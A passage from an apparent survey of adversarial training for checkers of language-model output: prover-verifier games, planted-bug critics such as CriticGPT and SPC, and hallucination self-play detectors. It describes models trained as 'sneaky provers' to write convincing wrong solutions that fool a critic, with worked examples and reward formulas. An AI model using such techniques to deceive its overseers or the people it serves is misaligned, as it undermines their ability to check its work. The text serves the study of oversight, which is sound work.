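At the equilibrium, the critic isn't penalized for rejecting correct solutions that neither prover writes. It can therefore reject any solution it can't follow, so the helpful prover has to write solutions the critic can follow. This is the theoretical reason to expect the game to produce easily checked text, even though it never rewards clarity directly.

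Real models don't meet the proof's assumptions. A language model samples its text at random and can produce only some of the possible mappings, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the critic can reach zero loss. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found a further weakness in the version by Anil and colleagues, where the generator sends a single message. In that version, equilibria match reliable checking only if the two models' strategies are restricted. Hammond and Adam-Day relaxed the restrictions and constructed a problem that has a valid checking procedure, but for which reaching equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one. Their alternative lets the critic ask questions over several messages and scores both models on their worst case instead of their average.

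### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and a public collection of grade-school word problems, plus 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT. They gave half the problems to the critic and half to the generator, so the two never trained on the same problem.

Each round starts by training the critic on pairs of solutions to the same problem. It uses the same pairwise loss as reward models, except that the known answer determines which solution should score higher. In the first round, all the solutions come from the generator before any adversarial training, so the wrong ones contain ordinary mistakes. In later rounds, provers from every earlier round supply some of the solutions. Half of the solutions from each source are correct.

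The critic then stays fixed while the generator trains by reinforcement learning. A coin toss decides its role for each problem. The sneaky instructions request a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and forbid pointing it out. For each problem and role the generator writes a batch of solutions. With $V'$ for a solution's score minus the average of its batch, the reward is

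$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a sneaky batch, in which every solution is meant to be wrong, has four solutions with $V'$ of 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −2, and only the first and third are wrong. The rewards are 2, −0.5, −1 and −1. The second solution is correct and so fails at its task, but it earns more than the third, which is wrong but unconvincing. This violates the theorem's first condition on $r$. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritized being convincing over suiting the role because training went better that way.

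They also tried a reward closer to the theorem's conditions, giving any solution that didn't suit its role a constant low reward. The sneaky prover then quickly began giving wrong answers but only slowly became convincing, and later critics were not consistently harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles, so the critic could tell correct solutions from wrong ones by recognising which prover wrote them. They trained a very small classifier to do the same. Under the reward above, it was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to guessing in the last. Under the constant low reward, it remained good throughout. This is the same problem of a tell, and it would affect any design in which one set of instructions produces nearly all the bad examples.

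Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round, and only the collection of solutions carries over. A wrong solution that fooled the last critic is now in the new critic's training data, labeled as wrong. To fool the new critic, the sneaky prover has to write something off-distribution relative to that data, or at least something the critic did not learn to catch from it.

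### What the critic learned to withstand

In the main run, the critic had a thousandth of the generator's pretraining compute. In every round, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but this took more and more training steps. Because the two provers share weights, the slowdown might have come from interference between the roles. To check, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate generators purely to attack the critic, using three rewards. One was the critic's score alone, as in ordinary training against a reward model, and that attack counted as successful once the generator's accuracy fell below 20%. Attacks using the other two rewards counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and their average score matched that of the helpful prover's correct solutions.

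These attacks also took longer in later rounds, and larger critics resisted them better. From the second round on, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a critic with a hundredth of the generator's compute. Two of them still succeeded against a critic with a thousandth of the generator's compute until the fifth round. Kirchner and colleagues interpret this as an increase in the compute an attacker would need, and they note that a fuller test would include many other attacks.

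Training worked well only when the critic was neither too small nor too large relative to the generator. It behaved similarly for critics with between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the generator's compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable, and the generator produced rambling text with incorrect arithmetic. A critic as large as the generator did not become more robust from round to round, and the generator's solutions, though often correct, were hard to read. Badly chosen settings may be the cause, but the paper also suggests that a sneaky prover similar to the critic can more easily simulate its mistakes. If so, a setup like Yang and colleagues', where the generator and critic start as copies of one model, has a disadvantage that a large gap in size would avoid.

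The kind of error that survived changed over the rounds. OpenAI's announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives two sneaky solutions to the same problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age. The round 1 solution correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. The round 3 solution multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. All its arithmetic is right, so a reader will notice the error only by going back to the question. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, as one would expect if the flaws were becoming confined to a single place in each solution.

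### How well people could judge the solutions

The motivating comparison was a generator trained only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but it came to write longer, largely unintelligible solutions that solved each question in several ways. According to OpenAI, people with little time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

For the main test, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgements. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, randomly assigned from a mix of rounds. Judges became more accurate and faster on the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, they did about as well on these as on solutions from the generator before reinforcement learning,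 although the trained generator solved many more problems. The paper shows the accuracies only as plots.

The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the result supports the claim that the game makes ordinary errors easier for people to spot. For anyone who plans to deploy the helpful prover, that claim is more useful than one about deliberate deception, which the test did not cover. The researchers also left out problems on which a generator's sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round, so the result covers problems of medium difficulty for the model.

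According to the paper's abstract, people also became worse at judging sneaky solutions. The evidence is a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Ten people judged the solutions, with up to one minute for each, and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice would have raised their accuracy in later rounds and fatigue would have lowered it, so a fall in accuracy could come from tiredness as well as from better deception. Even so, people labelled a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions correctly. It is plausible that errors which fool a small critic also fool people, but the pilot is weak evidence for it.

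Some of the benefit may depend on giving the generator a sneaky role. In another version from the same pilot, the generator had no role and only maximised the critic's score, while the critic kept learning from the generator's correct and wrong solutions. The critics mostly became more robust, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds.

### The accuracy cost, and a translator to avoid it

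The checkable generator was about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for the one trained only for correctness. OpenAI says it kept half of the gain from training. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss a "legibility tax" and suspect that their design exaggerates it. The generator has to work out the answer and present the proof in the same text, so requiring readable proofs also limits how it can think. They suggest having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution.

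*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) trains a solver for correctness alone and then freezes it. A second model, the translator, turns the solver's text into a checkable solution. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it receives the known correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The paper changes the definition of completeness so that the critic must accept the translation whenever the answer is correct, but the answer need not always be correct, which is more realistic. Kim and Lee prove that, under this definition, equilibria correspond to translators that are both faithful and checkable.

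The faithful translator has to present the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. To avoid giving it an incentive to make wrong answers look good, the training reward again uses the known answer. A translation with an above-average score receives that score as its reward if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

The test of the method used 16,000 grade-school problems, with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as critic. The results below are for 1,024 held-out problems after eight rounds.

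| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it was almost guaranteed to lose very little accuracy. The 22.3% is harder to interpret because it comes from Kim and Lee's own reproduction of the game by Kirchner and colleagues, which used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, a different loss for the critic, other prompts and much smaller models. They also gave the sneaky prover the known answer and stopped after four rounds. The drop of 35 points is much larger than the 20 at OpenAI. Besides the coupling of the two goals, Kim and Lee give another possible cause, which is that their single generator had no room to reason before writing its proof. An experiment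 that gave it that room would show how much of the drop the translator actually removes.

It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They report that the sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests a stronger critic, and that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. But they report only the critic's average scores, not how often it accepted the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total.

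### What known answers can and cannot support

Every design here needs a validator during training, which uses known answers to label the critic's examples and to check whether the generator has done what its role requires. Known answers are easy to get for school mathematics and for programs with test cases, but the people who most want a checkable generator have questions that nobody has answered yet. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a generator trained on a range of problems with known answers will stay checkable on other problems, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

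Hammond and Adam-Day also tested the idea outside mathematics. They had GPT-4o-mini insert subtle bugs into some human solutions to Python programming problems, typically by changing about seven characters, and kept a buggy version only if it failed at least one test case. GPT-4o then tried to persuade GPT-4o-mini that a program was correct. After eight rounds of fine-tuning, critics that could question one or two generators over several messages were about 11% more accurate than a critic trained alone. Part of that lead came from a weak baseline, because the training kept only the examples on which the critic had guessed correctly, which made the lone critic reject more and more programs. Correcting for this raised the lone critic's average accuracy a great deal and changed that of the other designs little. The correction also improved every design's worst cases, meaning the programs that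 a critic got wrong in all ten attempts.

These experiments differ most from the theory that inspired them in how they handle worst cases. A true interactive proof limits the chance of accepting any false claim, whatever the generator writes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that good average performance can hide systematic failures, and that a language model can serve as the critic in such a proof only if someone can establish that limit for it. *Trust but Verify* (2026) likewise warns that completeness and soundness do not automatically hold when the critic is a language model with fixed weights. Nobody has established such a limit for the critics described here, so the evidence is that particular attackers failed within a particular number of steps.

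Training also makes the attackers more persuasive. Hammond and Adam-Day note that training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one could produce a model that also manipulates people. In these experiments the skill was limited to school mathematics and short programs, but applying the method to medical or political questions would require training a sneaky prover for those subjects too.

The mathematical games also judge a solution only by its final answer. A solution with two errors that cancel out counts as correct, and the critic learns to accept it. One of Kim and Lee's sample outputs shows a milder form of the problem. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The faithful translator in round 8 writes 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the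 same two steps and gives 126. The written steps are correct in both texts, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right. Kim and Lee rightly present the faithful version as shorter and more direct, but *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of this kind of text, where every step makes sense but the reader has to supply some of the crucial reasoning. Because the answer is the only label, training doesn't reward including the missing step. Rewarding it would require a critic that judges the steps themselves, and examples of steps that are subtly wrong.

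## Planting errors in single steps of reasoning

A simple way to get subtly wrong steps is to plant errors in correct work. Grading the critic is then easy, because each error and its location are already known. At first people planted the errors, and within a year language models were doing it instead.

### Bugs that people inserted

CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review computer code, learned mainly from errors that contractors had planted by hand. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explain that a contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The instructions were to run an existing critic on the altered code three times and keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. Nobody enforced this rule strictly, but it made the bugs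 noticeably harder to find. The researchers also updated the contractors' critic twice, so contractors tested many of the bugs against an early CriticGPT instead of ChatGPT.

The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. A reward model learned from these rankings, and CriticGPT trained to score well on it. When two people compared critiques of ordinary code, they often disagreed about which was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, even at finding bugs that nobody had planted.

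In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes. People with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did.

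McAleese and colleagues checked whether planted bugs had a giveaway like the one in the prover-verifier games. They trained classifiers to distinguish altered code from unaltered code, and the small ones struggled, so the bugs had no obvious signature. But the bugs were more severe on average than ChatGPT's own mistakes and harder for people to spot, and CriticGPT learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs instead, hoping the results would be closer to what a model normally writes.

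### How SPC plants an error and checks it

In *SPC* (short for "self-play critic"), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted errors in solutions to math problems. Their "sneaky generator" rewrites one step of a correct solution, whereas the sneaky provers above write whole solutions. The generator and the critic both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters.

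Before the games start, both models learn from PRM800K, a large public collection of model-written solutions in which people have marked each step right or wrong. It includes pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. GPT-4 described how to turn the right step into the wrong one, and the generator learned from 13,000 such examples. The critic learned from 21,800 short critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels. SPC's games need no human labels beyond these.

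In a game, the generator receives a problem, a partial solution and the latest correct step. It chooses one of five error types and rewrites the step accordingly:

- a logical error
- a calculation error
- a misreading of the problem's conditions
- a wrong rule, formula or property
- a wrong approach.

A third model, the solver, tests whether the rewrite leads to wrong answers. It finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The rewrite counts as an error only if the solver reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. If the rewrite passes this test, the critic sees the problem, the partial solution and the altered step, and writes a short analysis that ends in "correct" or "incorrect". If the critic catches the error, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error,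 the scores are reversed. The generator also gets −1 for a rewrite that fails the solver test, and the critic never sees that rewrite.

Suppose a ticket costs £40, the price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, and the task is to find the cost of five tickets. The first step of the solution raises the price to £44, the second lowers it to £39.60, and the third multiplies by five to get £198. The generator has to put an error in the second step. The table shows four possible rewrites with invented outcomes, assuming the solver succeeds in all four attempts from the original step.

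| Rewritten second step | Solver's successes | Critic's verdict | Generator | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fall cancels the rise, so the price is £40 again. | 0 of 4 | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| 10% of 44 is 4.04, so the price is £39.96. | 0 of 4 | Incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| 44 × 0.9 = 36.90, so the price is £36.90. | 2 of 4 | None | −1 | None |
| 44 × 0.9 = 39.60, so the price is £39.60. | 4 of 4 | None | −1 | None |

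The first rewrite uses a wrong rule, and its answer of £200 looks tidier than the right one. After this game, training makes the generator more likely to write such steps and the critic less likely to accept them.

The third rewrite contains a real error, but the solver noticed and repaired it in two attempts, so SPC treats the rewrite as a failure. The test measures whether a step ruins the solution, which is not quite the same as whether the step is wrong, so it also discards errors that leave the final answer unchanged. The opposite mistake is more worrying. If a true but misleading step led the solver to a wrong answer every time, SPC would label the step as an error and penalise the critic for accepting it. Chance can produce wrong labels too. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, but if it was four, a rewrite that left the solver a 30% chance of success on each attempt would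 still pass as an error about a quarter of the time, since $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$.

Chen and colleagues did not have people check a sample of the labels, so we don't know how many are wrong. They did show that the generator needs the solver's verdict. In one experiment, they trained it only on rewrites that had passed the solver test, rewarding it for fooling the critic but never penalising it for harmless rewrites. The share of its rewrites that passed fell from 21.5% before any games to 12.1%, presumably because it learned to make changes so subtle that most did no damage. With the penalty, the share rose to 33.6% over two rounds.

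### What two rounds of games achieved

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three collections of mistakes that models had made on their own and people had labeled. They used equal numbers of correct and erroneous steps, so guessing would score 50%. ProcessBench normally requires a critic to find the first error in a complete solution, so the scores below are not comparable with other published ProcessBench scores. The last two columns split the DeltaBench average into recall of correct steps (the share the critic accepted) and erroneous steps (the share it caught).

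| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench | DeltaBench, correct steps | DeltaBench, erroneous steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any games | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After round 1 | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After round 2 | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

Most of the gain on ProcessBench came in the first round. With 3,400 test steps, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance could explain the second round's rise from 76.8% to 77.7%. The evidence that the second round helped is stronger on PRM800K, where it added 3 points. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that wrote the first drafts of the critic's training examples scored 75.2% on ProcessBench. The critic started below that score and passed it in the first round.

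The critic's average score on DeltaBench rose by 5.6 points because it objected to fewer correct steps, but the share of erroneous steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. Its F1 for finding errors, which the paper doesn't report but which follows from the two recalls, fell slightly, from 58.7% to 57.2%. Someone who has to investigate every objection would therefore prefer the trained critic, while someone who mainly wants to avoid missing errors would prefer the critic from before the games.

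DeltaBench contains long chains of reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1, while the games used short solutions from ordinary chat models, so DeltaBench's steps are off-distribution for the critic. The first round of training made the critic more lenient on DeltaBench but stricter on PRM800K, which is closer to its training data. On PRM800K, recall of erroneous steps rose from 74.2% to 86.1%, and recall of correct steps fell from 67.8% to 59.4%. The critic still did better on DeltaBench than a process reward model (a critic that scores each step) trained on PRM800K, which caught only 26.8% of the erroneous steps.

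### Steering a solver's search

A critic that judges single steps can intervene before a solution is complete. In SPC's search, the solver writes one step, and the critic checks it before the solver continues. If the critic rejects the step, the solver rewrites it, but after five attempts the search moves on regardless. A false rejection usually only adds some computing, but a missed error stays in the solution and affects every later step.

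The next table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. "Vote" means the solver produces five solutions and the most common answer is used as the final answer.

| Solver | Alone | With SPC | Vote | Vote with SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% | 54.5% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 94.0% |

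The critic helped all three solvers, including one with more than four times its parameters. A single search with SPC did about as well as a vote without it, and combining the two worked best. The combination beat a vote weighted by the PRM800K process reward model by 2.4, 0.6 and 2.2 points, small margins on 500 problems. It also took extra computing to produce the rejected steps and the written critiques.

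Results on the harder AIME 2024 competition are less certain because it has only 30 problems. Adding SPC to the vote raised Qwen's score from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference of two problems. Without a vote, the distilled DeepSeek model scored slightly lower with SPC (52.6%) than alone (53.8%).

### Why the opponents had to match

In the second round, Chen and colleagues improved the critic only after they switched the generator's opponent from Critic-1, the critic trained in the first round, to Critic-0, the critic before any games. The generator from the first round won just 13.2% of its games against Critic-1. Training on data from these games together with the first round's data lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%, which wiped out most of the first round's gain. Against Critic-0, the same generator won 32.5% of its games. Training Critic-0 afresh on the first round's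 data and the data from these games gave a score of 77.7%.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the lopsided games led to overfitting, and they compare the critic to a chess player who learns most from opponents of similar strength. The way they choose training examples suggests a more specific reason. In the first round, the critic wrote four critiques of each planted error, and the researchers paired right verdicts with wrong ones on the same step. This pairing raised the round's score from 75.0% to 76.8%. An error yields a pair only if the four verdicts differ. If the critic misses each error with probability $p$, independently each time, the chance of that is

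$$1 - (1-p)^4 - p^4.$$

At a miss rate of 13.2% the chance is 43%, and at 32.5% it is 78%. These are upper limits, because some errors are easier to catch than others, which makes unanimous verdicts more common. So in the lopsided games, fewer planted errors could supply a pair, and those that did may have been less varied.

Other training methods explicitly favor tasks of intermediate difficulty. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for inserting bugs that a repairing model fixes in some attempts but not all. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) discards any task that a model solves in none or all of eight attempts.

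However, SPC's two runs differed in more than the balance of the games. The successful run trained Critic-0 on critiques that Critic-0 had written. The failed run used newer critiques by Critic-1, and the paper is unclear about which critic that run started from. The drop could also have come from training one critic on another's critiques. Handicapping Critic-1, or strengthening the generator until it won about a third of its games against Critic-1, would have tested the effect of imbalance more cleanly. The result is good evidence that an extra round can do harm, but weaker evidence that imbalance was the cause.

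### Planted errors and natural ones

All three of SPC's benchmarks contain natural mistakes, so training on planted errors also helped its critic with natural ones, but such transfer is not guaranteed. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted errors into worked solutions and trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to announce each mistake and correct it. On small Sudoku puzzles, one model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, another model recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones.

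Wu and colleagues tried to make the multiplication errors realistic, and their program could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of the models' natural errors. They suggest that natural errors depend on context in a way that randomly placed ones don't. A model that writes a wrong digit has usually given that digit a fairly high probability at that point, and may well do so again when it checks. Their models were correcting their own work, so a separate critic might do better.

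Training can also combine planted errors with natural ones. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model to write tests that reject faulty software repairs, and scored the tests on planted faults and the model's own failed repairs. After training, the tests rejected 87.4% of natural incorrect repairs, up from 73.0%, though the mixture makes it hard to tell how much the planted faults contributed.

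Training the generator can widen the gap between planted and natural errors. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model injects bugs into software and another role repairs them, with test suites used to judge success. Tests can show that a bug breaks the program, but not that a programmer would make that mistake. Choi and colleagues found that their own bug-writing model, which had 7 billion parameters, drifted towards bugs that were hard to fix but unrealistic. The repairing model improved at first, then got worse, especially on bugs that people had written. They then rewarded the generator for resembling a set of 900 reference bugs and mixed those bugs into the repair training. Together, these changes raised the average repair rate from 29.1% to 36.1%. The rate was 29.5% with the mixing alone and 30.9% with the reward alone.

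SPC has some protection against this drift, because its generator first learned from natural mistakes in PRM800K and a KL penalty discouraged it from moving far from that starting point. Its critic also trained on natural mistakes before the games began. The results therefore don't show how well planted errors would work without natural ones to start from.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* replaces the solver with a program that compares the altered step with the original. The program requires the two to be similar in length and wording, then uses algebra, numerical tests and unit checks to decide whether the new step is wrong. A solver's ability to recover from an error no longer affects the label, but the method needs a worked solution for every problem. The reward is also more finely graded, with the generator getting +1 for an error that the critic accepts, 0 for one that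 it catches and −1 for leaving the step correct. Half of the critic's examples are correct steps, and the rest come from both current and earlier generators so that the critic can still detect old errors.

One of the paper's examples shows the errors becoming subtler during training. The task is to find the chance of rolling a 2 with a die whose faces change after the first roll. Early in training, the generator miscounts the odd faces. Later, it correctly finds a chance of 1/3 in one case and 1/6 in the other, but takes their simple average and gets 1/4. The second case is twice as likely as the first, so the right answer is 2/9. The arithmetic is correct, so to find the error a reader has to notice that the average should be weighted.

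The paper reports that its critic improved solvers' accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over the best earlier process reward model. Some of the averages behind this figure must be wrong, because they give one solver a gain of 12.6 points although its score rose by no more than 6.4 points on any benchmark. A plain average of the individual scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

Increasing the generator from 8 billion to 13 billion parameters helped more than doing the same for the critic, perhaps because a larger generator makes a wider range of errors. The critic's remaining failures fit that explanation. It repeatedly accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions, including one that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms do not alternate in sign. The paper suggests that the generator struggled to plant errors of this kind. If so, more rounds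 with the same generator would have given the critic little practice at finding them.

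## Training a detector of unsupported claims against a model that fabricates them

The designs described so far use known answers, worked solutions or test cases to label their bad examples. A summary of a news article comes with none of these, so a reader can check it only against the article. A detector of unsupported claims automates that comparison. It receives a document and a claim, or a longer response containing many claims, and returns a verdict. Some also return the spans, or exact words, that the document does not support.

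*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a large collection of errors that models made on their own. Six chat models from 2023 answered everyday questions from three passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured records of details such as parking and Wi-Fi, a task called data-to-text. Annotators marked the unsupported spans in all 17,790 responses. In one example, a passage says that 3D ultrasounds work best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30, but the model recommended weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. Annotators also marked details that may well be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record doesn't mention payment.

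Locating an error is harder than noticing one. Two RAGTruth annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) took another dataset in which several people had marked the same responses and scored each person against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted shared characters and 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly. Because span scores depend heavily on the scoring rule, most comparisons between detectors use only the verdict on whether a response contains an error.

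### Detectors trained on a fixed stock of examples

Annotating real errors is slow, so developers began to generate examples with large language models. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, had GPT-4 write different documents for the same claim. Suppose the claim is that a town's bridge is older than its station. GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish this only when combined, such as one that dates the bridge to 1890 and one that dates the station to 1905. A document supports the claim only if it contains both sentences. Another of their methods summarises part of a real document and deletes the document's sentences one at a time, while a language model checks which facts in the summary still have support.

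About 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an older dataset were enough to train a detector with 770 million parameters. It averaged 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues compiled from ten existing sets of human-labelled claims. GPT-4 averaged 75.3% at more than 400 times the cost. Both figures are balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones. The detector does not mark which words in a claim are unsupported.

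Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FactCG* that the manufactured claims were simpler than real ones. They counted how many linked facts a reader has to combine to verify a claim. A single fact was enough for 71% of the MiniCheck claims based on real documents, but for only 43% to 51% of the supported claims in RAGTruth. To make harder examples, they turned each document into a network of people, places and things joined by the relations stated in the document. They picked a chain of three or four relations, had GPT-4o write a claim covering the whole chain, and then had it delete one relation from the document, which left the claim unsupported. The label therefore comes from how the example was built rather than from a model's judgement. With the same base model, these examples raised the average on LLM-AggreFact from 74.1% to 77.2%, while GPT-4o scored 75.9%.

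Lei and colleagues' detector still accepted many claims for poor reasons. When they took claims it had correctly accepted and removed a sentence needed to verify each one, the detector changed its verdict in only 45% of cases.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same data as FactCG but added reasoning and a short explanation, written by DeepSeek-V3.2, to each example. Filters then reduced the training set from 52,000 examples to 28,000 by dropping those where DeepSeek's verdict was wrong, those where the explanation didn't help, and those useful for too few kinds of claim. An 8-billion-parameter detector learned from the remaining examples and then trained further with reinforcement learning. It earned one point for the right verdict and another if its explanation led an untrained copy of the same base model to the right verdict. Its macro-F1, the mean of the F1 for unsupported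 claims and the F1 for supported ones, averaged 86.4% on twelve datasets, compared with 78.2% for FactCG and 81.2% for a version trained without the filters.

Yang and colleagues argue that all such detectors eventually stop improving because a fixed generator's fabrications follow patterns that soon become easy to detect. This is a real concern in group-relative training, where a detector learns nothing from an example it gets right in every attempt. However, the results of Si and colleagues suggest that a detector can learn more from a fixed set of examples than an earlier detector did, though their larger base model and DeepSeek's explanations must account for part of the gain.

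A detector might also learn to recognize the habits of the model that made the errors instead of comparing claims with documents. The results in *HalluPeer* (2026) are fairly reassuring about this. Its detectors learned from errors that one model inserted into scientific peer reviews, and their scores changed little on errors from two other models. On 1,161 real reviews, a 32-billion-parameter detector found all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified. But it also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without errors (about 250), so only about one flag in 14 was correct.

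### How the generator earns its reward

In *Hallucination Self-Play*, the generator adapts as the detector improves. Both start as copies of one base model, then train separately and exchange only text and rewards. The detector first learns from RAGTruth's human labels. One version of the detector lists the unsupported spans directly, and an empty list means "supported". Another version reasons in writing before it lists them. RAGTruth contains no written reasoning, so Yang and colleagues had the base model produce several attempts at each example and kept those that found every marked span.

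The generator needs only its prompt and no examples, and the prompt doesn't specify what kind of error to make. The questions come from HotpotQA, a public dataset in which each answer requires facts from more than one passage. To answer the thallium question, for instance, a model has to identify Crookes and then find the year he died.

If the detector flags a fabrication in $d$ of its ten judgements, the generator's reward is

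$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d = 0 \\ 1 - d/10 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

| Detections out of 10 | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0 |

The formula gives nothing for the two extremes, which would teach the detector nothing. It also determines how difficult the generator should make its fabrications. If the detector catches a fabrication with probability $p$ each time, independently, the average reward is

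$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p - (1-p)^{10}.$$

The generator's average reward is highest, at about 0.70, when the detector's chance $p$ of catching the fabrication is about 0.23. A fabrication that the detector catches half the time earns 0.50 on average, and one that it catches 1% of the time earns only 0.09. Training therefore favors errors that the detector catches about a quarter of the time and gives the generator little reward for errors that the detector almost never catches. In SPC, by contrast, the generator's reward depends on a single verdict, so it is highest for errors that the critic never catches.

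### Keeping the fabrications false

Nothing in this formula requires the answer to be wrong. Suppose the generator gives a correct, fully supported answer and the detector has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging it each time. The average reward is then 0.69, almost as much as the best possible fabrication would earn. The training data would label this answer as unsupported, so the detector would learn to reject good text. The generator can also avoid the task by refusing to answer or writing something vague.

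Yang and colleagues added two gates to stop the fabricating model from earning reward with correct answers. A fabrication passes the missing-answer gate if it doesn't contain the known answer from HotpotQA, either word for word or, in the base model's judgement, under another name. It passes the new-name gate if it contains a named entity, such as a person, place or date, that appears in neither the question nor the passages. A standard program picks out these entities. An answer earns the reward if it passes either gate and gets zero otherwise.

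A separate check catches trivial answers, using keywords to identify refusals and the base model to identify answers that avoid the question. Either kind of answer gets −1, regardless of the results from the gates and the detector.

To see how these rules work together, suppose the passages say that William Crookes, an English chemist born in London, discovered thallium and died in 1919, and that Lamy discovered thallium independently. The table shows six invented answers and assumes the detector would flag each one in three of its ten judgements.

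| Answer | Known answer missing? | New entity? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crookes died in 1905. | Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| Crookes died in 1919. | No | No | 0 |
| Crookes died in Manchester in 1919. | No | Yes | 0.7 |
| Crookes died in 1919 after a long illness. | No | No | 0 |
| Crookes, a chemist from England, died in 1919. | No | Yes | 0.7 |
| Lamy and the English chemist Crookes discovered thallium independently. | Yes | No | −1 |

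The first three answers and the last one get the intended result. The "long illness" is unsupported, but it earns nothing because it involves no new entity and the answer includes the correct year. The passages support the answer about a chemist from England, but they contain "English" and not "England", so a program that compares entities literally would wrongly treat it as a fabrication.

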